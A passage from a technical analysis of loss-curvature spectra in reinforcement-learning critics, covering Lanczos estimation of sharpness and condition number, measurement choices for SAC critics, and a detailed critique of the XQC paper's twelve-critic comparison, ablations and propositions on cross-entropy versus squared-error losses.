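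The largest Ritz value from any of the starts estimates the sharpness. Taking this value from the list of Ritz values is safer than reading it off the plotted curve, where one outlier among a million eigenvalues has only a millionth of the area and is easy to miss. Kurtosis can be computed with the formula in the previous section, using Ritz values in place of eigenvalues and the weights ωᵢ in place of 1/n. The mean in that formula needs the same substitutions.

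In the example, two steps give a kurtosis of 1.50, correct to two decimals. In general, m steps reproduce the first 2m − 1 moments of the start-weighted distribution exactly. Kurtosis depends on the first four moments, so three steps give its exact value for any given start.

The random starts are the larger source of error. The previous section's spectrum, with one eigenvalue at 1 and 999 at 0, has a kurtosis of 998. The outlier's weight averages 0.001 but varies widely between starts. Averaging the density over ten normally distributed starts gives a kurtosis between about 540 and 2,500 nine times out of ten. Leaving out the weights would be worse, because if each of 90 Ritz values counted equally, the kurtosis could never exceed 88, however large the network. Palenicek and colleagues do not report whether they weighted their Ritz values.

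### The smallest eigenvalue and κ

After m steps, q₁ to q_m span the space of vectors p(H)q₁, where p is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. The largest Ritz value is the highest curvature along any direction in this space. In exact arithmetic, it therefore never exceeds the true sharpness, and more steps cannot lower it. Convergence is fast when the top eigenvalue lies far from the others, because a low-degree polynomial can then be large at that eigenvalue and small at the rest.

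The eigenvalue with the smallest absolute value is usually one of many near zero. A low-degree polynomial that is large there is also large at thousands of neighbouring eigenvalues, so a Ritz value near zero represents a group of eigenvalues. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ_max/m². They ran 1,200 steps on a language model with 168 million parameters, and their error bands agreed with the rule. The bands were wider for the Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix. The researchers attribute the difference to the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, which give the algorithm two ends of the spectrum to resolve and so halve the effective number of steps.

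With 90 steps, the rule puts the limit at λ_max/8,100, or about λ_max/2,000 after the halving. Palenicek and colleagues do not report how many steps they ran. If they kept the 90 steps of the procedure they adapted, the method could not reliably measure any κ above a few thousand. For positive eigenvalues that run smoothly down to zero, the smallest Ritz value shrinks roughly as 1/m², so doubling the number of steps, m, would roughly quadruple the estimated κ for the same critic.

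However, more steps do not always raise the estimate of κ. In the last row of the table, one Ritz value falls at −0.020, in the gap between the eigenvalues 1 and −1. Two steps therefore overestimate κ by a factor of 50, and a third would bring the estimate down to 100. The Hessians of critics also have negative eigenvalues, so estimates of their κ can be too high or too low.

Rounding errors also cause the vectors q₁, q₂, …, which are perpendicular in exact arithmetic, to gradually lose that property. "Ghost" copies of eigenvalues that the algorithm has already found then appear among the Ritz values. The original eigenvalue's weight is mostly split among the copies, so they do little harm to a weighted density, but they inflate a simple count of outliers. Meterez and colleagues found that subtracting only the components along the last two vectors lost accuracy at around 100 steps at any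 precision. Re-orthogonalization fixes this by storing all the vectors and subtracting the components along every one of them at each step.

The precision of the stored vectors also affects how accurately the tail is estimated. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored the vectors in a 16-bit format, but saw no difference between 32 and 64 bits. Granziol and Juarev saw little change with a different 16-bit format, but they were comparing the overall shape and the outliers, which need less accuracy than the eigenvalues near zero. Even 32-bit numbers have a relative precision of about 10⁻⁷, so an eigenvalue that is exactly zero can be computed as a ten-millionth of the largest one, which makes a singular Hessian appear to have a κ of ten million.

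A published κ therefore depends on how it was measured as well as on the network. By the softmax argument in the previous section, the true κ of Palenicek and colleagues' CE critics is infinite, yet the published values are finite. The XQC paper defines κ as max|λ|/min|λ|, whereas its project page uses λ_max/λ_min, which gives a different answer if some eigenvalues are negative. Neither source specifies whether the denominator is the smallest Ritz value, the smallest above some cut-off, or an average over random starts. The paper refers readers to the project page for the code, but how the code takes the minimum could not be established.

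Comparisons between critics can still be informative if they all use the same procedure, particularly if the order of the critics stays the same with other random starts and other values of m. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to, for example, the thousandth largest would be a more robust measure. Meterez and colleagues show how to compute upper and lower bounds on an eigenvalue's rank from a Lanczos run, so this ratio could have an error band, though the band would not include variation from the random start.

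The computation is practical for critics of this size. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 processors, to store their 1,200 vectors. For a critic with 800,000 parameters, 1,200 vectors take up less than 4 gigabytes, and 90 take up 0.3 gigabytes.

### Choices specific to reinforcement learning

The Lanczos algorithm requires H to stay the same at every step, so the loss must not change during the measurement. In SAC, the target depends on a next action sampled from the policy, and sampling a new one for each Hessian-vector product would change H partway through. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) deal with the same problem when they plot the loss of SAC critics in *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. They compute the targets once for a fixed batch and freeze the actor and the weight of the entropy bonus.

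Fixing the targets requires choosing which point in training they come from. Targets from the target network at the checkpoint give the loss that the critic was minimizing at that time. Liu and colleagues usually take them from the final policy instead, which gives an early critic different temporal-difference errors and therefore a different Hessian. Including the target's dependence on the parameters leads to the update Jacobian, which is generally not symmetric, so the Lanczos algorithm above does not apply to it.

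**Loss and optimizer.** The constant multiplying the squared error, the reward scale and any weight decay all affect the eigenvalues. The optimizer also matters if the aim is to describe its steps. For Adam, Meterez and colleagues use the preconditioned Hessian P⁻¹H, where P is diagonal and contains the square root of each parameter's average squared gradient, plus a small constant. Its eigenvalues equal those of the symmetric matrix P⁻¹ᐟ²HP⁻¹ᐟ², so the Lanczos algorithm needs only two extra rescalings per step. The raw and preconditioned spectra can differ greatly. In their language model trained with large batches, the largest negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were much larger in magnitude than the positive ones, probably because Adam divides by almost zero for units that are rarely active.

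If the spectrum of an MSE critic is measured on a replay batch of 256 recorded steps, the batch size Palenicek and colleagues used for training, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most 256 nonzero eigenvalues. Small batches also tend to exaggerate sharpness because, without BN, the Hessian of a large dataset is the average of the Hessians of its batches, and the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices cannot exceed the average of their largest eigenvalues. Modest samples seem to be enough for language models. In *Learning Rate Matters*, about 500 training examples gave a stable estimate, and Granziol and Juarev found that 30 times more data barely changed the spectrum. These results may not carry over to critics, because a replay buffer mixes data from many past policies.

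The measured spectrum also depends on whose buffer the batch comes from. A robot that has learned to run visits different states from one that keeps falling over, so if each critic is measured on its own agent's data, a difference in spectrum may come from the data rather than the critics. Using a shared batch avoids this problem, but it measures some critics on states they rarely trained on.

The same critic has different Hessians depending on whether batch normalization (BN) uses batch statistics or running statistics. With batch statistics, each prediction depends on the other examples in the batch, and derivatives also pass through BN's means and variances. Ghorbani and colleagues define their loss per batch for this reason. With running statistics, BN uses stored averages and becomes a fixed shift and rescaling. Doubling a layer's weights then changes the output, and the layer loses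 the zero curvature in the direction of its weights that scale invariance guarantees. Palenicek and colleagues send (s, a) and (s′, a′) through the network as one joint batch during training, so a measurement on (s, a) alone would use different statistics.

SAC's two critics have separate parameters. The Hessian of their summed loss has the eigenvalues of both, so if one critic has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and the other has 1 and 0.01, each has a condition number of 100 but the pair has a condition number of 10,000. Liu and colleagues examine only one of the two critics.

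Palenicek and colleagues measured the spectrum at 20 checkpoints over a million environment steps. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, they were 50,000 steps apart and could easily miss a short instability. In one failed run by Liu and colleagues, the critic loss spiked at about 30,000 steps, between their snapshots at 20,000 and 50,000. Palenicek and colleagues also summarize each architecture by an interquartile mean, which can hide such events because it drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

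Given all these choices, a reader would need at least the following to interpret or reproduce a critic's spectrum:

- the loss, including constants, reward scale and weight decay
- the parameters included, and whether the Hessian is raw or preconditioned
- the source of the targets and of the next actions
- the size and origin of the replay batch, and whether all critics share it
- the BN mode and the make-up of the batch that BN normalizes
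- the number of critics and how their results are combined
- the checkpoints, the seeds and the averaging method
- the number of Lanczos steps and random starts, the precision, and the use of re-orthogonalization
- the rule for the denominator of κ, and the value of κ at half and double the number of steps

Palenicek and colleagues report the loss, the checkpoints and the five seeds, but not the number of Lanczos steps or random starts, the batch used to compute the Hessian, or the batch normalization mode during measurement.

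### Cheaper substitutes

Kalra and colleagues use a measure called critical sharpness, which doesn't require Hessian-vector products. It is defined as λ_c = 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next step would increase the loss. To find η_c, they double or halve a trial learning rate until they have one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The method works at a scale where Lanczos runs take a lot of compute, and they applied it to language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

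On a quadratic loss, critical sharpness equals the directional sharpness from the previous section, so it can be far below λ_max. In that section's example of a start near the valley floor, critical sharpness is about 2, while λ_max is 100. It therefore describes the next step better than the worst possible step. It also accounts for the optimizer without a separate calculation, because the trial steps follow the actual update. When Kalra and colleagues trained small transformers with a version of Adam, critical sharpness followed the trend of the preconditioned sharpness.

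For a critic, the batch and targets would again have to stay fixed during the search. Adam's momentum averages past gradients, so it can point uphill on the current loss, particularly just after the targets have moved. Even a tiny step then raises the loss, so η_c is zero and critical sharpness is infinite regardless of the curvature. The search also covers only one direction, which is not enough to estimate κ or kurtosis.

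Another shortcut is to plot the critic loss over a plane. In *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) record the critic's weights throughout training and use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which they varied most. They then compute the loss on a grid in that plane, keeping the states and targets fixed. Their sharpness index is the highest loss on a small circle around the final weights, relative to the loss at those weights, divided by the interquartile range of the loss over the grid. This index is not an eigenvalue, and it depends on how far the grid extends. Their anisotropy index is the logarithm of κ for the 2 × 2 Hessian in the plane.

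In the later paper, Liu and colleagues compared a SAC run that learned to control a spacecraft's orientation with a failed run of ADHDP, an older method that learns from each step as it arrives. SAC had a higher sharpness index (0.73 against 0.11) but much lower anisotropy (3.7 against 10.4). If the logarithm is natural, κ was about 41 for SAC and 33,000 for ADHDP. The runs differed in algorithm as well as outcome, so they are weak evidence that anisotropy causes failure. Two other SAC runs failed. In one, the critic's weights grew along a single direction that accounted for 96.5% of their variance. In the other, the final surface was about as smooth as in the successful run, although the spacecraft never stabilized. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shape of the surface alone does not predict whether control succeeds.

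A plane also leaves out nearly all of the parameter space. The SAC critics had two hidden layers of 256 units, so each had more than 65,000 weights. In the successful run the plane captured 86% of the variance in the recorded weights, but this measures how far the weights moved, not how the loss curves. Weights can move far in directions of low curvature while only oscillating over short distances in directions of high curvature. If the full Hessian has eigenvalues 1000, 1 and 1, and the plane contains only the last two directions, κ is 1 in the plane and 1000 in the full space. For a positive definite Hessian, the κ of a plane cannot exceed the κ of the full space, so a low value in the plane does not rule out bad conditioning in the full space.

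The plots show large-scale features that eigenvalues at one point cannot, such as steep rises in the loss far from the current weights and sudden jumps in the path of the weights. But they save little computation, since a grid of 50 by 50 points requires 2,500 evaluations of the loss, while 90 Lanczos steps take about as much computation as 180 gradients.

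## Twelve critics compared: spectra and returns on one task

Palenicek and colleagues built twelve critics by crossing three choices: batch normalization (BN), layer normalization (LN) or neither; weight normalization (WN) or free weights; and a squared-error (MSE) or cross-entropy (CE) loss. They trained all twelve on dog-trot, a DeepMind Control Suite task in which a simulated dog must trot. They chose a hard, high-dimensional task so that their findings would not be artifacts of a toy problem. The highest possible return is 1,000.

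The researchers trained each design from five random seeds for a million environment steps and estimated the spectrum at 20 checkpoints in each of the 60 runs. They describe this as, to their knowledge, the first such analysis for deep reinforcement learning. That seems fair for a crossed comparison of critic designs that relates whole spectra to returns, but it would be too broad for Hessian measurements in general, because other groups had published narrower ones by 2023, such as the largest eigenvalue alone.

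### Spectra, condition numbers and returns

The BN critics had compact spectra that stayed stable throughout training, without significant outliers. The LN critics had larger eigenvalues overall and a few large outliers that grew during training. The condition number κ of the BN critics was consistently about an order of magnitude lower than that of the critics with LN or no normalization, and it fluctuated less. The paper's introduction describes the gap between BN and LN as "orders of magnitude", but the results section supports only one order of magnitude. Switching from MSE to CE also lowered κ, as did adding WN. The critic with BN, WN and CE had the lowest κ of the twelve and the highest return.

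To relate the spectra to returns, Palenicek and colleagues calculated the interquartile means of κ, the largest eigenvalue and the kurtosis for each design, over all seeds and the whole of training. They plotted each mean against the design's interquartile mean return at one million steps. Designs with a lower κ and a smaller largest eigenvalue tended to have higher returns, a trend the researchers call clear and strong, though they give no correlation coefficient.

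The paper makes a weaker claim about kurtosis. It reports that BN critics consistently had lower kurtosis than LN critics, but it does not say that kurtosis tracked return across all twelve designs. The lower kurtosis probably means fewer outliers here, since the BN critics' plotted spectra show no notable outliers.

The plots include a thirteenth critic for reference, from SimbaV2, a larger agent published in 2025 that keeps its weights and hidden features at unit length. SimbaV2 doesn't use BN, yet its κ was similarly low and its returns were strong, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to BN. However, SimbaV2 isn't an independent check, because it also has a CE loss and constrained weights.

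The paper concludes from these plots that a smoother, better-conditioned loss is "a key driver of performance" in deep reinforcement learning. The project page makes the more cautious claim that better conditioning correlates with better performance.

### The XQC algorithm

Palenicek and colleagues then built an agent, XQC, around the best of the twelve critics. XQC is soft actor-critic (SAC) with a different critic and a few supporting changes. The critic has four hidden layers of 512 units, each made up of a linear map, then BN, then ReLU. Another BN layer normalizes the network's input.

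BN needs special handling in a critic because the replay buffer's actions come from older policies and the targets' next actions come from the current one, so the two sets of inputs have different statistics. XQC follows CrossQ, a 2024 algorithm that brought BN into the critics of continuous-control agents, in joining the recorded pairs (s, a) and the next pairs (s′, a′) into one batch, so that BN normalizes both with the same mean and variance. CrossQ dropped the target network, but XQC brings it back, as Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues note in *XQCfD* (2026), which extends XQC to learning from expert demonstrations.

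XQC also places BN before the activation, whereas CrossQ places it after. XQC's order gave better returns, and it makes the layer's output independent of the size of its weights for any activation function. With BN after the activation, this holds only for functions such as ReLU, whose output scales in proportion to their input.

XQC's critic outputs a categorical distribution over 101 possible returns, in the style of C51. Such a critic can represent only returns within a fixed range, so XQC divides each reward by a running estimate of the return's standard deviation. Weight normalization (WN) keeps the weights of each linear layer at unit length. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025), by the same group, had added it to CrossQ to keep training stable when the agent makes many updates per environment step. XQC also adds a schedule for Adam's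 learning rate, which the researchers say becomes useful once the effective learning rate no longer drifts by itself.

The discount factor is γ = (T/5 − 1)/(T/5), where T is the episode length in decisions, and γ is kept between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode of 500 decisions gives γ = 0.99.

### Results on 70 tasks

The main evaluation covers 55 proprioceptive tasks, in which the agent observes quantities such as joint angles and velocities instead of images. Of these, 25 come from the DeepMind Control Suite, 14 from HumanoidBench (whole-body control of a simulated humanoid), 10 from MyoSuite (models of muscles and bones) and 6 from the older MuJoCo benchmark. XQC used the same hyperparameters on every task and ran for a million steps with ten seeds per task. The score is the area under the curve of normalized return.

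XQC matched or beat the recent agents SimbaV2, CrossQ with WN, BRO, and MR.Q on all four benchmarks. It did especially well on HumanoidBench and the hardest DeepMind tasks. XQC performs as well as SimbaV2 on average over the 55 tasks, according to the paper's text, but outperforms it according to the project page.

Some of the comparison scores came from other groups' published results, and the number of seeds varied from ten for SimbaV2 to three for BRC, a very large agent designed to learn many tasks at once. On the DeepMind tasks, BRO chose a new action at every simulator step, while XQC held each action for two steps. This difference probably matters little, since XQC did about as well when it chose an action at every step.

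XQC's clearest gains over SimbaV2 are in size and compute. It has about 2 million parameters against SimbaV2's 9 million, and needs about a fifth of the arithmetic and less than a hundredth of what BRC needs. The savings in time are smaller. On the MuJoCo humanoid, with a desktop graphics card, XQC trained at a 60% higher frame rate than SimbaV2, but once trained it ran slightly slower because its policy network is larger. Palenicek and colleagues conjecture that good conditioning lets a small network do so well. But SimbaV2's critic had a similarly low κ on dog-trot, so a difference in κ can't explain why XQC needs fewer parameters to reach the same return.

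On 15 DeepMind tasks with camera images as input, Palenicek and colleagues compared XQC with DrQ-v2, a standard agent for learning from images. XQC did better or about equally well on most of them, with the largest gains on the three humanoid tasks, where the runs are ten times as long. They suspect that the gains are smaller on easier tasks because learning to interpret the images takes many samples whatever the critic.

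Both agents used the same image encoder, and the paper credits the gains to the well-conditioned critic. But its hyperparameter tables list other differences. XQC had four hidden blocks in both its critic and its actor, while DrQ-v2 had two in its critic and three in its actor. XQC also changed the design of the actor's layers. *XQCfD* reports that BN and WN are optional in the actor but often help. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better policy network, which does not directly affect the critic's Hessian.

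### Removing one component at a time

Each ablation replaced one component of XQC and kept the others. The ablations ran on all 55 proprioceptive tasks with five seeds each. The table shows their effect on return alongside the findings from dog-trot.

| Change to the critic | Effect on the dog-trot spectrum | Loss of return over 55 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BN replaced by LN | growing outliers, κ about ten times higher | largest |
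| CE replaced by MSE | higher κ | second largest |
| WN removed | higher κ | smallest, still substantial |

All three changes lower return, most of all on HumanoidBench and the hard DeepMind tasks. Each also raises κ, so the returns and the spectra agree in direction. A stronger test would be whether the change that raises κ the most also lowers return the most, but the spectra come from a single task and the return losses are averages over 55 tasks.

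Replacing BN with LN also raised the effective learning rate, so Palenicek and colleagues tried the LN version with half the learning rate, and it did even worse. They take this as evidence that LN critics perform worse because of their conditioning.

The result helps separate two ways a bad spectrum could do harm. If the LN critic were failing because its steps overshot along the sharpest directions, halving the learning rate should have helped, since it doubles the sharpness at which gradient descent stays stable. If the problem were slow progress along flat directions, smaller steps would slow learning further, which is closer to what happened. But any critic that already learned too slowly would also do worse at half the rate, whether or not its Hessian was the cause. A run with a higher learning rate would have been informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

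XQC was robust to most other changes. Its returns rose about as steeply as SimbaV2's with more updates per environment step, up to 16, and wider or deeper networks performed as well or better.

In response to reviewers' requests for more measurements of conditioning, Palenicek and colleagues added skip connections to XQC at depths of four and six layers, tried batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, and added a weight decay of 0.0001. None of these changes meaningfully affected conditioning or performance. This is consistent with a link between the two but is weak evidence for it, because testing the link requires designs with different κ. The weight-decay result is also hard to interpret because the effect on the Hessian depends on how the decay is applied. A penalty inside the loss shifts every eigenvalue of the Hessian upwards, whereas decay that the optimizer applies separately, as AdamW does,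 leaves the Hessian's formula unchanged.

The additional tests also included plain networks with two, four and six layers and no normalization. The paper says only that the overall results agree with its main finding.

### How far twelve points can go

Twelve designs are a small sample, and effectively an even smaller one because they combine the same few parts. Six have a CE loss, six have WN, and four have BN. If replacing LN with BN, adding WN and switching to CE each raised the return by 150 for reasons unrelated to curvature, and each also happened to divide κ by ten, the logarithm of κ and the return would be perfectly correlated among the eight designs with BN or LN, even though κ had no effect on return.

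The components have other effects that could raise returns. For example, BN puts the recorded and next actions on a common scale. The plot can't separate these effects from those of conditioning.

WN also works differently in the critics without BN or LN. It leaves the output of a normalized layer unchanged but limits how strongly an unnormalized network can respond to its input. A random 512-by-512 weight matrix with a norm of 1 shrinks a typical signal about 23-fold, and without BN or LN nothing restores the signal's size before the next layer. If an unnormalized critic with WN does badly, poor conditioning is therefore only one possible cause.

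In the normalized critics, weight growth flattens the loss in the normalized layers but not in the output layer. If the largest eigenvalue belongs mainly to the output layer and the smallest to the normalized ones, this growth alone raises κ. WN stops the growth, which may account for some of its reported benefit for conditioning. The growth could still matter for learning, because it lowers the effective learning rate.

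The 60 individual runs could support a sharper analysis than the twelve points do. Runs of the same design share all their components, so if those with lower κ tended to earn higher returns, the components could not be the reason. Five seeds are too few to show this for one design, but subtracting each design's average and pooling all 60 runs would leave 48 degrees of freedom, which might be enough to detect a strong relationship. The published plot cannot show such a relationship because it averages over seeds.

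If we average κ over all of training, we may mistake an effect of good learning for its cause. A better policy changes the states in the replay buffer and the critic's targets, and both affect the Hessian. A design that learns well for some other reason could therefore end up with a different spectrum because it learned well, and the average over 20 checkpoints would include those later spectra. The direction of the bias isn't obvious, because good returns could make the loss harder to fit by spreading out the targets, or easier by making the data more regular.

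Two changes to the analysis would remove the influence of the return on the measurement of κ. The first is to predict the return at a million steps from κ at the first few checkpoints, before the returns have diverged, which the existing data should allow. The second is to measure all the critics on a shared batch with shared targets. Neither change would rule out that a component affects κ and return separately.

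### Returns on other tasks

The results on the other tasks show that XQC is a good agent, but they give little evidence of why, since the paper measures critic spectra only on dog-trot. Palenicek and colleagues describe the hardest benchmark tasks as notoriously ill-conditioned, and suggest that XQC does well on them because its critic copes better with such problems. Measuring κ on HumanoidBench would test this explanation, but the paper does not do so. Other groups have so far published few such measurements. *V-Simba* (2026), on learning control from images, compares the largest Hessian eigenvalue of four network architectures, but again on only one simulated-dog task, Dog Stand.

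Returns can also vary widely when the critic's design stays the same. *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026) combined the XQC critic with three different actors, using eight seeds each. On Dog Run, the SAC actor reached a return of 486, DIME reached 483, and the paper's own actor, SoftGAC, reached 666. On a humanoid stair-climbing task, their returns were 288, 298 and 447, respectively. The critic's spectrum may have differed between these agents because each actor collects its own data, but the paper compares only their returns. Still, a κ measured for a critic design with one actor can't be enough to predict the return with another.

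Atari games are another check on whether the ranking of the components carries over. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) added BN to C51 on 26 games. When the target network normalized its inputs with stored averages, the area under the learning curve was 48% of that of C51 without normalization. When it used the current batch's statistics instead, the figure was 154%, and BN also beat LN. The two versions had the same network and loss function, and first differed in their targets. So how well a critic with BN performs can depend heavily on a choice that isn't among the listed components.

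The same study trained PQN, an agent with neither a replay buffer nor a target network, for 400 million frames. With a squared-error loss, PQN finished at 4.59 with BN and 4.14 with LN, on a scale where 1 is human performance. With a cross-entropy loss, both versions finished at about 4.67. On the continuous-control tasks, by contrast, replacing BN with LN in a cross-entropy critic hurt performance more than either of the other two ablations.

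The full XQC agent also ranks differently on Atari. After 5 million frames it scored 1.02, above TD3 (0.55), an older actor-critic method, but below MR.Q (1.30), which it had matched or beaten on continuous control. It beat MR.Q on 9 of the 26 games.

Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues measured no Hessians, so these results neither confirm nor refute the link between κ and return. The PQN comparison would be a good test of it. If BN still gave a much lower κ than LN with the cross-entropy loss, a large difference in conditioning would have had no effect on the final return. If the two had similar condition numbers, their equal scores would match what the conditioning account predicts.

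## Why normalization and cross-entropy change the spectrum

Among the twelve critics on dog-trot, those with batch normalization (BN) or a cross-entropy (CE) loss had lower condition numbers. The Hessian's two terms partly explain why. An earlier section gave these terms for squared error, and the chain rule gives corresponding terms for any loss.

### The two terms of the Hessian

Take a single recorded step and let f₁, …, f_d be the critic's outputs for it. An MSE critic has one output, the value Q, and a CE critic has one for each possible return. The gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the parameters is

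∇L = Σₒ gₒ∇fₒ,

where gₒ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to output o. The vector g is the output gradient. Both gₒ and ∇fₒ depend on the parameters, so differentiating again with the product rule gives two terms:

H = JᵀAJ + Σₒ gₒ∇²fₒ.

The Gauss-Newton term is JᵀAJ, and the other term is the residual term. The rows of J are the gradients of the outputs, and A contains the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For squared error, JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the earlier sections. For a batch, each term is an average over the recorded steps. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) write the split in this form in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

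The table compares the two losses. Here p stands for the probabilities the CE critic predicts and t for those in its target.

| | MSE critic, ½(Q − y)² | CE critic, −Σ tᵢ log pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Output gradient g | Q − y | p − t |
| Largest possible length of g | no limit | √2 |
| A | 1 | diag(p) − ppᵀ |
| Largest eigenvalue of A | 1 | at most ½ |
| Nonzero eigenvalues of JᵀAJ per recorded step | at most 1 | at most 100, with 101 returns |

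An MSE critic that is wrong by 100 has an output gradient of 100. The size of the CE output gradient is at most √2, which it reaches only when the critic and the target each put all their probability on a single return and the two returns differ. The distance between those returns doesn't matter. If the critic puts all its probability on 150, the gradient is the same size whether the target puts all of its probability on 50 or on 148.

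### A value error of 100

The two-weight critic Q = w₁w₂ from earlier, with both weights at 1, shows what this does to the eigenvalues. If the target is −99, the error is 100. The Gauss-Newton term has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the residual term has 100 and −100. The two terms share eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues of the full Hessian are the sums, 102 and −100.

In a cross-entropy version of this example, the possible returns are 0 and 200. The logit for 200 is w₁w₂, and the logit for 0 is fixed at 0. The critic then gives 200 a probability of 0.731 and predicts a value of 146.2. If the target probability is 0.231, the target value is 46.2 and the error is again 100, but the gradient of the loss with respect to w₁w₂ is only 0.5.

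| Critic with a value error of 100 | Gauss-Newton term | Residual term | Hessian | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2, 0 | 100, −100 | 102, −100 | 1.02 |
| MSE, returns counted in units of 200 | 2, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 | 5 |
| CE, returns of 0 or 200 | 0.39, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.89, −0.5 | 1.8 |

The CE critic's sharpness is about 114 times lower than the first MSE critic's. Most of this gap comes from the units, since measuring returns in units of 200 reduces it to a factor of 2.8. The sharpest critic has the lowest condition number κ, because a very large residual term enlarges the positive and negative curvature about equally. Bounding the output gradient therefore limits sharpness but does not by itself lower κ.

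### The bounds in the XQC paper

Palenicek and colleagues explain the advantage of cross-entropy with four propositions and a theorem. L_f is the most the critic's outputs can change per unit change in the parameters, and λ_f is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian of any single output, ∇²fₒ. Assumption 1 is that λ_f is finite over all inputs and parameters.

- **Proposition 1:** the output gradient of squared error has no upper limit.
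- **Proposition 2:** the output gradient of cross-entropy has length at most √2.
- **Theorem 1:** if a scale-invariant CE critic has a fixed parameter norm C, the relative size of a gradient step, η‖∇L‖/‖θ‖, is at most √2 ηL_f/C.
- **Proposition 3:** under Assumption 1, the κ of an MSE critic has no upper bound, even with weight decay.
- **Proposition 4:** under Assumption 1, a CE critic with weight decay μ² = 2λ_f + ε has κ ≤ (4λ_f + L_f² + ε)/ε.

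Propositions 1 and 2 follow directly from the formulas for g. Similar bounds appeared earlier. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) proves that the gradient of the categorical loss with respect to the state features stays bounded however noisy the observations are. *How Does Return Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (2022) uses the loss's smoothness to show that stochastic gradient descent on it is stable, meaning that changing one training example has little effect on the result.

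Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, make the same comparison for regression with fixed targets. Their bound on the parameter gradient for cross-entropy contains Σ|tᵢ − pᵢ|, which is at most 2, whereas the bound for squared error contains the absolute error. They also tested on four datasets whether cross-entropy helps because it makes the network learn more about the distribution, and concluded that the gains come from easier optimization. This is evidence that cross-entropy helps optimization even without bootstrapped targets, but they did not measure κ in a critic.

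Theorem 1 combines Proposition 2 with the chain rule, and its constant is correct. The theorem applies only approximately to XQC, because XQC's output layer has no batch normalization after it and is therefore not scale-invariant. The theorem also assumes a plain gradient step, whereas XQC trains with Adam.

The proof of Proposition 3 has more serious problems. For a scalar critic with error e, it puts the Hessian's eigenvalues between μ² − 2|e|λ_f and μ² + 2|e|λ_f. The upper bound omits the L_f² that the Gauss-Newton term can add, and the factor of 2 is unjustified. The correct range is μ² − |e|λ_f to μ² + L_f² + |e|λ_f.

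Even with the constants corrected, the proof is incomplete, because it gives a range of possible eigenvalues without showing that the extreme ones occur. For example, a linear critic with bounded features has λ_f = 0, so it satisfies Assumption 1, and with weight decay its κ is at most (L_f² + μ²)/μ² however large its error. The proof can be replaced only by one of a weaker claim, that the assumption does not guarantee a bound on κ. With weight decay, the two-weight critic's lower eigenvalue is μ² − e, so for any μ², an error of e = μ² makes κ infinite.

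The bound in Proposition 4 is correct. The absolute values of p − t sum to at most 2, so the residual term cannot lower an eigenvalue below −2λ_f, and the weight decay raises every eigenvalue to at least ε. The bound is slightly loose because the paper takes the largest eigenvalue of A to be 1. Using ½ would halve the L_f² term.

The bound is finite when μ² exceeds 2λ_f for all parameter values, but that much weight decay would remove most of what a neural network can learn. The penalized loss would be strictly convex and have a single minimum. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so all units in a layer would have to be identical at that minimum. A critic 512 units wide could then do no more than one with a single unit per layer.

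XQC uses no weight decay and offers the propositions as a "formal intuition" for its measurements. Weight decay would also do little in XQC's normalized layers, because weight normalization (WN) fixes the norm of their weights, which makes the penalty constant. The penalty would formally add μ² to the eigenvalues, but it wouldn't change the differences in loss between the weights that the critic can reach.

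Even where the bound applies, it may be far above the true κ. With λ_f = 1, L_f² = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is 10,401, which is compatible with a κ of 2 or of 10,000. Nor is such a bound unique to cross-entropy. If an MSE critic's errors never exceed B, weight decay of Bλ_f + ε gives

κ ≤ (2Bλ_f + L_f² + ε)/ε.

At B = 2, this is the formula in Proposition 4. XQC represents returns between −5 and 5 in its experiments with camera images. An MSE critic whose predictions and targets stayed in that range would have an output gradient of at most 10.

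A CE critic's predictions stay in range automatically, whereas an MSE critic needs clipping or something similar. Bellemare and colleagues report that clipping DQN's values to a range like C51's made performance significantly worse in most games, so limiting the values is unlikely to be the whole benefit of a categorical critic. A Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, would be a cleaner test of whether capping the output gradient matters, because it does this without limiting the values or predicting a distribution. If XQC had the same κ with a Huber loss as with cross-entropy, the cap would be a good explanation for cross-entropy's effect on κ.

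Another possible explanation, which the propositions do not cover, involves the Gauss-Newton term. On 256 recorded steps, this term has at most 256 nonzero eigenvalues in an MSE critic, but up to 25,600 in a CE critic with 101 returns. Early in training, when the predicted probabilities are nearly even, each nonzero eigenvalue of A is about 1/101, so cross-entropy spreads a small amount of curvature over many directions, whereas squared error concentrates more curvature in a few.

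### How batch normalization can remove outliers

For an MSE critic, let m be the average of the gradients ∇Qᵢ over the batch, and let dᵢ = ∇Qᵢ − m. The Gauss-Newton term is then

(1/n) Σ ∇Qᵢ∇Qᵢᵀ = mmᵀ + (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ.

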